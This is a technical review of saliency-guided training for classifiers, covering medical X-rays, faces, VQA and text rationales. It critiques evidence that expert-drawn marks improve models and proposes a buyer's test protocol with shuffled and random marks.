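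Software also tests each feature on 30 images of the class and drops it if Grounded-SAM finds it in 15% or fewer, so five detections are enough to keep it. Those detections may still be wrong, since Grounded-SAM could outline something else when given the words "long beak". Another check measures how well the outlines cover the whole object. It can catch outlines that fall on the background, but not a wing mistaken for a beak.

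Some systems need a person to supply more than the class name. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, generated maps for two handwritten-digit datasets that contain deliberate shortcuts. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch at the edge of the image reveals the digit.

| Dataset | No guidance | Methods using human-supplied guidance | Maps generated from words |
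|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% to 50.9% | 64.9% |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.8% | 97.2% to 99.0% | 96.2% |

The generated maps worked better than the human guidance on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. But the instructions for DecoyMNIST listed "corner patch" as background, so someone already knew what the shortcut was. For ColoredMNIST, the researchers reduced each map to a thin band around the digit's edge so that the network would use shape instead of colour. Generating the maps saved them from marking thousands of images, but a buyer would still have to find out what is misleading the model before writing such instructions. Yang and colleagues also warn that the vision-language model may introduce its own biases.

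### AutoFocus-IL

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. A driving network, for instance, might learn to brake when a light on its dashboard comes on, even though the expert was braking for a pedestrian.

The system first shows 25 frames of a recording to a vision-language model, which describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds and tracks those objects through the recording. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model uses the current frame and the expert's action to select the objects that matter for that action. The saliency map has a blurred spot on each selected object, plus fainter spots where the objects were in the previous four frames. A penalty then reduces the driving network's response to anything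 outside the spots.

In a driving simulator, the average score rose from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes used in training and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. Gong and colleagues also compared the system with six methods that use human gaze or marks. It beat the best of them by about 2 points on both sets of routes, but its standard errors were 3.9 and 2.8 points, so the generated maps may be no better than human ones. Even equal performance would be useful, because the generated maps need no gaze recording.

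That result depended on the fainter spots. Without them, the scores were 49.8 and 16.0, below those of the best gaze method on both sets of routes. Even with the right objects chosen, someone had to design a good way of turning them into a map.

The tests on a real robot arm were small. Across two tasks, each attempted ten times with distracting objects and ten times without, the arm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts using the generated maps and 8 of 40 without the maps.

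The title rules out only "extra" human annotations, and experts still provided 200 driving demonstrations and 100 for each robot setting. The detector also could not recognise the robot's gripper, so the researchers trained another detector for it. A hospital would probably have similar trouble detecting structures that rarely appear in everyday photographs.

If an important object is missing, the vision-language model can request another search, but Gong and colleagues describe no human check of the maps. They acknowledge that the system could miss an error if it judges a pedestrian on the pavement unimportant and the pedestrian then steps into the road. The set of visible objects hasn't changed, so the system doesn't reconsider.

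### Checking machine-made marks

None of these studies describes a person reviewing the machine-made marks before training. Crum and colleagues found the problem in the Inception teacher's maps after its students had failed, and checking a few dozen maps beforehand might have caught it.

A buyer can keep 50 human-marked images out of the teacher's training and compare the teacher's maps with the human marks. If two experts have marked the same images, their agreement shows how much overlap is realistic. The 50 images should include some from each hospital, camera or other source whose images the teacher will annotate, since a teacher may work well only on images like those it was trained on.

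An expert should also review a random sample of the maps that will be used for training. At $150 an hour, a radiologist who takes ten seconds per map could review 100 of them for about $42. If 10 are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 4% and 16%. If none are wrong, the rate could still be as high as 3%. People may be too ready to accept a plausible map, so the expert should mark some of the images before seeing the machine's version.

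## Testing whether the experts' marks improved the model

Accurate marks don't guarantee a better model, and a guided model can improve for reasons unrelated to the experts' knowledge. The most favourable evidence for guided training comes from a 2024 study by Boyd and colleagues, which compared CYBORG with conventional training on faces, irises and chest X-rays.

### The gains measured for CYBORG

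The researchers trained three networks ten times each, with and without the marks, using the same images and learning rate. The table gives the average AUC, with the standard deviation between runs for two of the columns.

| Task | Network | Conventional | CYBORG, same setting throughout | CYBORG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DenseNet | 0.528 ± 0.050 | 0.619 | 0.714 ± 0.013 |
| Faces | ResNet | 0.526 ± 0.057 | 0.617 | 0.669 ± 0.024 |
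| Faces | Inception | 0.555 ± 0.033 | 0.628 | 0.704 ± 0.024 |
| Irises | DenseNet | 0.881 ± 0.022 | 0.911 | 0.929 ± 0.009 |
| Irises | ResNet | 0.885 ± 0.024 | 0.916 | 0.921 ± 0.019 |
| Irises | Inception | 0.877 ± 0.023 | 0.905 | 0.917 ± 0.017 |
| X-rays | DenseNet | 0.734 ± 0.024 | 0.756 | 0.762 ± 0.004 |
| X-rays | ResNet | 0.733 ± 0.005 | 0.750 | 0.755 ± 0.004 |
| X-rays | Inception | 0.737 ± 0.007 | 0.749 | 0.753 ± 0.008 |

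Tuned guidance raised AUC in all nine comparisons, by 0.14 to 0.19 on faces, about 0.04 on irises and about 0.02 on X-rays. Each gain is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of random seeds is unlikely to explain it.

However, the researchers tuned the guided networks more than the conventional ones. For each guided network, they tried 95 combinations of α and map comparison and kept the one with the best validation AUC. They did no such search for conventional training, which might also have improved with a different learning rate or stronger regularisation. The middle column is a fairer comparison because it uses one setting for every task and network, although the researchers chose that setting using validation data from the same three tasks. On faces, that setting kept between half and two-thirds of the tuned gain.

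Boyd and colleagues also measured how many more labelled images conventional training needed to match human-guided training. It needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many iris images and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many X-rays. For faces, it was still behind after using ten times as many images, at which point the supply of real faces ran out.

These multiples can be used directly in the break-even formula. With DenseNet, marks on X-rays are worth adding if an annotated scan costs less than 6.1 times as much as a labelled one. If they helped as much as the gaze data did, the radiologist's 30-second circle, with a ratio of 1.33, would easily meet this threshold, but the ten-minute outline, with a ratio of 7.7, would not.

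### Replacing the marks with something else

Adding a guidance loss restricts what the network can do, and almost any restriction can reduce overfitting, even if the maps contain no useful knowledge. To separate this effect from any benefit of the maps' content, Boyd and colleagues ran their test of random noise and inverted maps on all three tasks, not only X-rays, and added a version with a single blurred spot in the centre of every image. They also tried software-drawn outlines of the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears. The table gives the AUC on faces.

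| Guidance | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.526 | 0.555 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.662 |
| Software outlines of features | 0.670 | 0.639 | 0.675 |
| Human maps | 0.714 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Central spot | 0.754 | 0.695 | 0.738 |

The central spot beat the human maps with all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so a spot in the middle covered roughly the area that people marked on average. The useful guidance was apparently to focus on the inner face, which can be applied to every image without annotation, and the 10,750 annotations added no measurable benefit beyond that.

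With Inception on faces, random noise produced about 80% of the gain that human maps did, and inverted maps produced about 70%. The researchers' conclusions that noise fell far short of human maps and that inverted maps did worse than no guidance therefore don't hold in this case.

The marks helped more on the other two tasks. On irises, the human maps raised AUC by 0.036 to 0.048, while noise raised it by at most 0.012 and the central spot lowered it. On X-rays, noise lowered AUC with every network, and the central spot changed it by less than 0.01 in either direction. The radiologists' gaze raised AUC by 0.016 to 0.028, so the gaze maps contained useful information that noise and a central spot lacked.

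Whatever the gaze maps added could still be general rather than specific to each scan. The comparison with noise doesn't rule this out, because noise doesn't look like a gaze map. The REFLACX researchers found that most of the match between gaze and abnormalities came from radiologists' general habits of looking, so the average gaze map, applied to every scan, might have worked as well as the individual maps. Testing this would require giving each scan another scan's gaze map, which the experiments did not include. The reported search for the best α and loss covered the software outlines but not the noise, the inverted maps or the central spot, so those three may have been at a disadvantage.

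### Random cues in visual question answering

The strongest evidence that a gain need not come from human knowledge comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a photograph. Models often guess the usual answer without using the picture. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this because the usual answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. For example, a model that has learned to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana would fail if most of the test bananas were green.

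Two guided methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. HINT penalises a model for ranking image regions differently from people. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both with useless cues. They made irrelevant cues by reversing the human importance scores, and random cues by drawing scores at random, either once or again in every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

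| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The useless cues worked about as well as the human ones, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that they are equally effective, but the gap was at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of 8 or 9. The HINT models trained on human cues and on useless cues were also either both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the questions.

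Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the guidance stopped the models from fitting the training data so closely. HINT with human cues reduced training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQA v2, where the usual answers are the same in training and validation, it reduced validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. One would expect these drops if the models relied less on the usual answers, which raise accuracy on VQA v2 and lower it on VQA-CP v2.

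They then tried to reproduce the gain without any cues, by adding a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero. For a correct answer with score p, the loss becomes

−log p − λ · log(1 − p)

The loss for a correct answer is lowest when its score p is 1 / (1 + λ). The experiment used λ = 1, which makes the best score 0.5, so the penalty discourages confidence. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data required no annotation and gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, between those of HINT and SCR with human cues.

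The human cues had some effect on how the models used the image. With HINT, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant regions in 29.8% of correct answers, a higher share than with the useless cues. This improvement did not make the answers more accurate.

### A reply to the negative result

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests are unfair to guidance. The models receive only a list of the objects that a detector found in the photograph. If the detector misses a dog or labels it a cat, a mark on the dog directs the model to the wrong information. In their data from GQA, another question-answering dataset, the detector correctly recognised all the relevant objects for only 30% of training questions. Matching marks to objects by position alone selected 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6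 had the right content.

They corrected the object lists in training and tested four guided methods on questions whose usual answers had changed. The best method, VisFIS, raised accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1% with the faulty lists. With the corrected lists, it raised accuracy from 45.4% to 48.7%, and from 62.5% to 68.8% on test questions where the detector had found everything relevant. HINT and SCR slightly reduced accuracy with the faulty lists but added about one percentage point with the corrected ones.

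The reply shows that guidance works only if the input contains the marked evidence. A buyer should check this before ordering, since a small nodule on an X-ray may disappear when the image is shrunk to 224 pixels. There is also some evidence that correct cues mattered. With VisFIS and complete information, the model scored 68.8% with cues checked for content and 66.4% with cues chosen by position.

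But the reply doesn't overturn the earlier result, because its comparison included no random cues and part of the gain could still come from regularisation. The cues also came from the data used to generate GQA's questions automatically, rather than from people marking what they looked at. When Reich and Schultz repeated the work with human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit. They draw no firm conclusion from this, because the photographs with attention maps had labels for only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and the questions relied more on common sense.

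### Whether better maps mean better predictions

An improved saliency map does not necessarily show that guidance worked. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this link in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In an artificial task, a network had to count crosses. A box in the corner revealed the answer in training but was misleading in the test. Networks that stopped relying on the box had better maps and better scores.

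On real X-rays, this link disappeared. The task was to detect pneumonia, and the scans of sick patients had boxes around the affected areas. In training, 90% of those scans were taken from one view, such as front to back, while most in the test were taken from the opposite view. A network that relied on the view to detect pneumonia would therefore do worse than guessing. The researchers ran the same kind of hyperparameter search for every method and trained each final version ten times. The IoU column shows how much the model's saliency map overlaps with the boxes.

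| Method | Use of the boxes | AUC with the shift | IoU with the shift | AUC without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked | Scrambles the pixels outside | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | Makes features of the full and scrambled images similar | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | Makes those features hard for a second network to tell apart | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
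| GradMask | Penalises gradients outside | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | Penalises gradients outside, with another formula | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

ActDiff had the best AUC under the shift but the worst maps. GradMask improved the maps but still predicted no better than guessing. When there was no shortcut to remove, guidance lowered the scores of three methods by at least 0.11 (last column).

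Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. A misleading feature can lie inside the marked box, where the marks can't exclude it. For instance, if one view produces brighter scans, the lungs will be brighter too. A network can also learn a pattern from inside the box and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere. Viviano and colleagues caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large, deliberate shifts.

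The validation set had the same reversed mixture of views as the test set, so the tuning used information about the shift that a buyer would rarely have. The reported gains under the shift may therefore be too high. The experiment also didn't include randomly placed boxes for comparison, so we can't tell how much the boxes' positions contributed.

A second experiment, on enlarged hearts, suggests that the marks need not be detailed. The shift was between two hospitals, and the only mark was a single circle, used on every scan to exclude the edges. Conventional training reached an AUC of 0.70, GradMask with the circle reached 0.74, and scrambling the edges reached 0.77, though the last result varied by 0.09 between runs.

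Changing the data may work better than either. When the researchers balanced the views between sick and healthy patients, conventional training reached 0.76 on pneumonia, higher than any guided method under the shift. The test set was also balanced, which made it easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a buyer who already knows the shortcut should try balancing the training data before paying for boxes.

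### Rationales in text

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A guidance loss penalised the model when the words that influenced it differed from the words people had highlighted. They tried 18 combinations of saliency method and guidance loss, running each three times. The table shows accuracy in percent for one of the better combinations. For the last column, software rather than people highlighted the words, marking every word that appeared in ready-made lists of emotional words.

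| Test data | No rationales | Human rationales | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, as in training | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 95.8 |

Rationales made no difference on familiar sentences and seemed to help on unfamiliar reviews. Joshi and colleagues describe this version's gains as statistically significant, but none of the three gains on unfamiliar reviews reaches twice its standard error, and the unguided model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs. The evidence is better for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a similar version raised the F1 score on unfamiliar data from 46.2 to 54.2, a gain of about 2.7 times its standard error.

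The word lists matched the human rationales, much as the central spot did on faces. But on tests of particular skills, such as handling negation and typing errors, only one of the models trained with word lists failed less often on average than the unguided model. Individual rationales may be more useful where a word's meaning depends on its context.

Joshi and colleagues also compared labels and rationales for equal annotation time, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences. Workers on Mechanical Turk took 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to highlight the reason when they already knew the label, and 263 seconds to do both. Doing both took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, well below the ratio of four for crowd workers drawing boxes.

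On unfamiliar reviews, half an hour of highlighting did about as well on average as 24 hours of labelling. This comparison may be misleading, because half an hour covers only 16 sentences. The extra labels lowered accuracy at first, and the researchers suspect this happened because the new annotators judged sentences differently from the original annotators. Highlighting avoided that problem because it used existing sentences.

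With a larger budget, the advantage reversed, and more labels helped more than highlighting alone. Another test used reviews that people had edited to change the right answer, and counted how often the model got both the original and its edited versions right. The score rose from 71.8% to 73.4% after 48 hours of highlighting alone, 77.1% with more labels, and 78.7% with new sentences that were both labeled and highlighted. Highlighting alone could not have used all 48 hours, because 1,000 sentences take only about 31 hours.

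### When the baseline is already guided

A newer guidance loss can beat an older one without showing that the marks are useful. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, start from the fact that a two-class network has two CAMs, one for the correct class and one for the wrong class. CYBORG guides only the first. They tried three ways of guiding both, partly because researchers have trained models to show misleading maps for the correct class:

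- Difference Salience subtracts the wrong-class map from the correct-class map and compares the result with the human map.
- Per-class Salience compares the correct-class map with the human map and the wrong-class map with its inverse.
- Contrast Salience guides the correct-class map with the human map and makes the wrong-class map the opposite of the correct-class one.

They trained DenseNet ten times with each loss. The table gives the average AUC and the standard deviation.

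| Guidance loss | Chest X-rays | Irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, human-guided | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.602 ± 0.029 |
| Difference Salience | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
| Per-class Salience | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.651 ± 0.023 |
| Contrast Salience | 0.855 ± 0.002 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

Changing the loss raised the AUC on faces from 0.602 to 0.651, but on chest X-rays all three new losses did slightly worse than the old one. The baseline with the old loss already uses the human marks, and the experiment has no conventionally trained model for comparison. The gain of 0.049 on faces therefore measures the effect of using the same marks differently, not what the marks themselves contributed.

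Piland and colleagues also kept the weights of the loss terms fixed instead of tuning them. Boyd and colleagues had reached 0.714 on the same face data with a tuned version of the older kind of loss, and 0.754 with a central spot. The two studies used different learning rates, so the comparison is rough, but tuning may matter as much as the choice of loss.

### A test protocol

A buyer can run a test that combines the comparisons these researchers made separately and adds shuffled marks. The buyer trains the same network in six ways, the first five with the same labelled images.

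| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Conventional | Gives the result without marks |
| Real marks | Gives the result to explain |
| Shuffled marks, with each image given the map of another image in its class | Keeps the usual size, shape and position of the marks but breaks their link to the image |
| Random marks, with patches of the usual size in random places | Keeps the guidance loss but removes the experts' knowledge |
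| A generic regulariser, such as weight decay or a penalty on confident answers | Shows whether any restraint would do |
| More labelled images for the same money | Shows whether labels are a better purchase |

The shuffling should stay within a class. If only sick patients' scans have marks, shuffling across classes would also change which class receives guidance. Each image should keep its wrong map throughout training, as it would keep its real one. If the maps change in every pass, training with a squared-difference loss is equivalent in expectation to training on the class's average map, by the same algebra that applies to several annotators' maps. Training on the average map is a useful additional comparison because the map is so easy to apply.

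The number of images for the last row follows from the cost formula. If N images have marks, the same money buys

N · (a + l + m) / (a + l)

labelled images, where a, l and m are again the costs of acquiring, labelling and marking one. With free images, a 90-second label and a 30-second circle, the money spent on 2,000 annotated scans would buy 2,667 labelled ones. If the buyer already has labelled scans that nobody has marked, this comparison needs no new expert work. The shuffled and random versions never do.

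Each version should get the same number of tuning trials. For the three with maps, these should include retuning α, since a weight that suits real marks may be too strong for random ones. For conventional training, the trials should be used for the learning rate and similar settings. Trying 20 settings three times each and then training the best one 12 times takes 72 runs per version, or 432 for all six. That is feasible for a small network and a few thousand images. A buyer with less computing power can try fewer settings, as long as the number is the same for every version.

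The number of final runs depends on how small a difference matters. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a true difference d four times out of five takes about

n = 16 · (s / d)²

runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With the conventional DenseNet's spread of 0.024 on X-rays, detecting a gain of 0.028 takes about 12 runs. Detecting half that gain takes about 47. Guided models often vary less, so comparing real with shuffled marks may take fewer. If s is 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.014 takes 9.

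As in the pilot, the main test set should contain the expected shift and should not be used for tuning. For example, a buyer could train on scans from two hospitals, tune on a third and test on a fourth. A second test set from the training hospitals would show whether the model does worse on familiar cases. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a sharp fall suggests that the guidance is acting as a regulariser.

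### Reading the results

| Result on the shifted test set | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Real marks beat all the others | The marks contain useful knowledge about individual images | Buy more while the pilot curve justifies it |
| Real and shuffled marks tie, and both beat random ones | Only the usual position of the evidence matters | Use one average map or a written rule |
| Real, shuffled and random marks tie, and all beat conventional training | The guidance loss is a regulariser | Stop buying marks and tune a cheaper regulariser |
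| Real marks beat shuffled and random ones, but a generic regulariser does as well | The knowledge is real but unnecessary | Use the regulariser, or test the two together |
| Real marks beat shuffled and random ones, but more labels do better | The knowledge is real but too expensive | Buy labels |
| Real marks do no better than conventional training | The marks, the loss or the input may be unsuitable, or there may be no shortcut to remove | Check these before buying more |
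| Real marks do worse than shuffled ones | The marks may be misleading the model | Look for a shared bias or an error in matching maps to images |

A better saliency map doesn't change any of these readings, although some buyers may want one for its own sake.

The comparisons also show how much of a gain depends on marking individual images. Suppose the AUC is 0.70 with conventional training, 0.73 with random marks, 0.76 with shuffled marks and 0.78 with real marks. Of the total gain of 0.08, 0.03 came from having any guidance loss at all, and another 0.03 came from the marks' usual size, shape and position, which an average map could probably supply. Only the remaining 0.02 required an expert to look at each image, though comparing only conventional training with real marks would attribute all 0.08 to the experts. The 0.02 is therefore the gain to weigh against the cost of annotating the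 rest of the images.

A non-significant difference is not enough to call two results a tie, because a test with too few runs will miss real differences. The buyer should decide beforehand on the smallest difference worth paying for, say 0.01, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between real and shuffled marks. If the standard error in the example is 0.004, the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.028. All of it is above 0.01, so the individual marks pass. An interval from −0.005 to 0.006 would be a tie. One from −0.01 to 0.03 would be inconclusive, and the buyer would then need more training runs, which are usually cheaper than more annotations.

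## Failures that remain in guided classifiers

Even if the experts' marks beat every alternative in such a test, the resulting classifier can still rely on the wrong evidence. The guidance loss affects where the model responds in the annotated training images. It doesn't determine which feature the model responds to there, and it doesn't directly constrain what the model does with other images.

### A shortcut inside the marked region

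Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine has a faulty detector that leaves a faint streak over the lower left lung. Staff use the machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, many of whom have pneumonia. When a radiologist circles pneumonia in the lower left lung, the circle also includes the streak.

Suppose two networks are trained on these scans, and one responds to the hazy tissue while the other responds to the streak. Each starts with a pneumonia score of −2 and adds 4 if it detects its feature. The score is therefore 2 with the feature and −2 without it, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

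| Scan | Network that uses the haze | Network that uses the streak |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, haze and streak | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Training hospital, neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New hospital, haze only | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| New hospital, streak only | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the affected area is the first of four cells, both networks have a CAM of (4, 0, 0, 0) on the first scan. Scaled to between 0 and 1, this becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), which matches the radiologist's mark exactly. The label loss is also the same, so training does not favour the network that uses the haze over the other network, which would miss every case at a hospital with a working detector.

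Circles around pneumonia elsewhere would help because they leave out the streak, but more circles around the same part of the lung won't, since each contains both features. Scans of healthy patients from the portable machine would also help, and they need labels but no marks.

Even the location a CAM highlights is approximate. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells, so a cell in the last layer draws on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers. A network can carry information about a tag near the edge of the scan into a cell over the lung, and the CAM will then highlight the lung.

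### What happens away from the training images

Many guided methods penalise the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels that people consider irrelevant. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can miss a large one. Suppose the brightness s of a patch is 0 in every healthy training image and 1 in every sick one, and the network's output is

(1 − cos πs) / 2

This curve is flat at both 0 and 1, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training image. But changing the patch from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1, so the network depends entirely on the patch and the penalty doesn't detect it.

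Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which assume that the unknown function has a specified degree of smoothness. They set the gradient for the shortcut feature to zero at every training point, then derive a lower bound on how much the output still changes when that feature changes by δ. The bound grows with δ and shrinks only if the function is very smooth, in which case it may be too smooth to fit the real evidence. The theorem doesn't cover CYBORG directly, because a CAM is not a gradient with respect to the pixels, but CYBORG also compares maps only on the training images.

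Heo, Piratla and colleagues found a clear example of a remaining failure in a trained network. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a decoy that revealed the label, with the two halves randomly swapped. They compared a network trained with a gradient penalty on the decoy half to one trained by changing the pixels in that half.

| Measure (median over training images) | Gradient penalty | Changed pixels |
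|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the decoy | 0.0023 | 6.7 |
| Gradient on the decoy relative to the digit | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The quantity that the penalty acts on was almost 3,000 times lower in the first network than in the second, but largely because the first network responded less to everything. Relative to its sensitivity to the digit, it was about five times as sensitive to the decoy as the second network. A network can therefore have a lower guidance loss than another and still rely more on the shortcut.

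### Perturbations instead of gradients

The alternative that Heo, Piratla and colleagues propose is to alter the irrelevant pixels during training and require the network to get the answer right anyway. The loss for one image becomes

label loss + α · (largest label loss after any allowed change to the irrelevant pixels)

An allowed change can alter each irrelevant pixel by at most κ. Two methods approximate the largest loss, since it is impossible to try every change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in small steps for a change that increases the loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates limits on the output that hold for all allowed changes.

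They tested both with and without the gradient penalty. As well as the digits, they used photographs of healthy and infected leaves with misleading backgrounds, and photographs of skin lesions, where about half the benign cases had a coloured patch beside the lesion. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst-scoring group of images, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
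|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Perturbation beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, but on the digits neither worked well without the other. A shortcut that fills half the image gives the network many redundant copies of the answer, and a search can't disturb them all. Heo, Piratla and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained on random perturbations. The model has D shortcut features and one real feature, whose noise has a variance of 1/K. The real feature gets a weight of K / (K + D). With K = 10, its weight is 0.91 when there is one shortcut feature and 0.09 when there are a hundred.

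Some of these results come from tests that favoured the methods. The validation digits had the same scrambled decoys as the test digits, so the researchers tuned their methods on the same shift they tested. For the leaves, they had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the test backgrounds with a uniform colour. This tests whether the network ignores the background, but photographs from a real field may differ in other ways.

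On the skin data, the guided classifiers also missed more cancers. Conventional training recognised 79.6% of the cancers, the gradient penalty 63.2%, and PGD with the penalty 70.4%. Even with PGD and the penalty, which did best on the worst group, the share of missed cancers rose from about 20% to about 30%. Only benign lesions had patches, so a network that relies on the patch will tend to treat its absence as a sign of cancer, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. These accuracies come from a single decision threshold, and a different one might recover some of the missed cancers, but a clinic would need to know about the increase before switching to the guided model.

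PGD also requires a lot of computation. A ten-step search adds ten forward and backward passes to every update, which makes training take more than ten times as much computation. IBP requires less, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than about four layers. Both methods need a mask marking what is irrelevant, and the researchers leave the effect of incomplete masks to future work. Neither method would help with the streak on the lung, since the radiologist's circle marks that area as relevant.

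### New hospitals and new generators

An average over several sources can hide a complete failure on one of them. The face results that Piland and colleagues reported as averages look very different when split by generator. The table compares the older guidance loss with their Difference Salience loss.

| Generator | Older guidance loss (AUC) | Difference Salience (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.713 | 0.804 |
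| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.710 | 0.797 |
| StyleGAN | 0.637 | 0.710 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| ProGAN | 0.576 | 0.555 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.376 | 0.348 |

The whole average gain came from StyleGAN2, which supplied some of the training faces, and its close relatives. On the other two generators, the new loss did slightly worse. The guided network's AUC of 0.376 on StarGANv2 means that it usually ranked a fake as more genuine than a real photograph. Someone who installed this detector for its average gain would be unprotected against an unrelated generator.

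The iris results also depended on the type of attack. When Piland and colleagues left one type out of training and tested on it, the older guidance loss reached an AUC of 0.919 for textured contact lenses but only 0.685 for artificial eyes.

Researchers have proposed adversarial training as a remedy for such shifts, on the theory that shortcuts resemble the small changes an attacker might make. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) combined it with saliency guidance to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The guidance came from the network's own gradients, without any marks from radiologists. For each scan, the method gave random values to the pixels with the lowest gradients, added an adversarial change, and trained the network to give nearly the same output as for the original.

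| Training | AUC on internal test | AUC on external test |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial with saliency guidance | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues' heat maps show that saliency guidance alone did not stop the network from using tags at the edge of the scan. The combined method did best on the external test, but the positive scans in that test came from a public collection drawn from many sources, while the negative scans came from healthy patients at one American hospital. A network could therefore have scored well by recognising the source of a scan. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that healthy lungs made the task easier.

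The gap between the last two rows is also small. Replacing 5%, 10% and 15% of the pixels gave external AUCs of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.79, so a 0.01 difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

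x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

If every input value shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny effects add up. If the average absolute gradient is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the loss rises by about 1.5, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.8 to about 0.18.

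Guidance might limit the damage by making the network ignore most of the image. If only a tenth of the pixels had any effect, the same attack would reduce the probability only to 0.69. However, CYBORG scales the model's map to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the human map, so the loss controls the map's shape but not its strength. The network can therefore become more sensitive inside the marked region, where an attacker can concentrate the changes.

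The most detailed test of saliency guidance under attack used no human marks. In *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) first tested Li and colleagues' gradient-based guidance without adversarial training. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to the network and used FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with momentum. All results are averages of five runs.

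On MNIST, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 reduced the accuracy of a conventionally trained network to 27.9%. With guidance, accuracy was 51.8% when the method replaced 30% of the pixels and 44.3% when it replaced half. On CIFAR-10, guidance raised accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.025 by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also combined guidance with adversarial training and compared several methods on MNIST under PGD with ε = 0.2.

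| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, using FGSM examples | 8.3% |
| Saliency guidance | 49.1% |
| Li and colleagues' combination | 49.0% |
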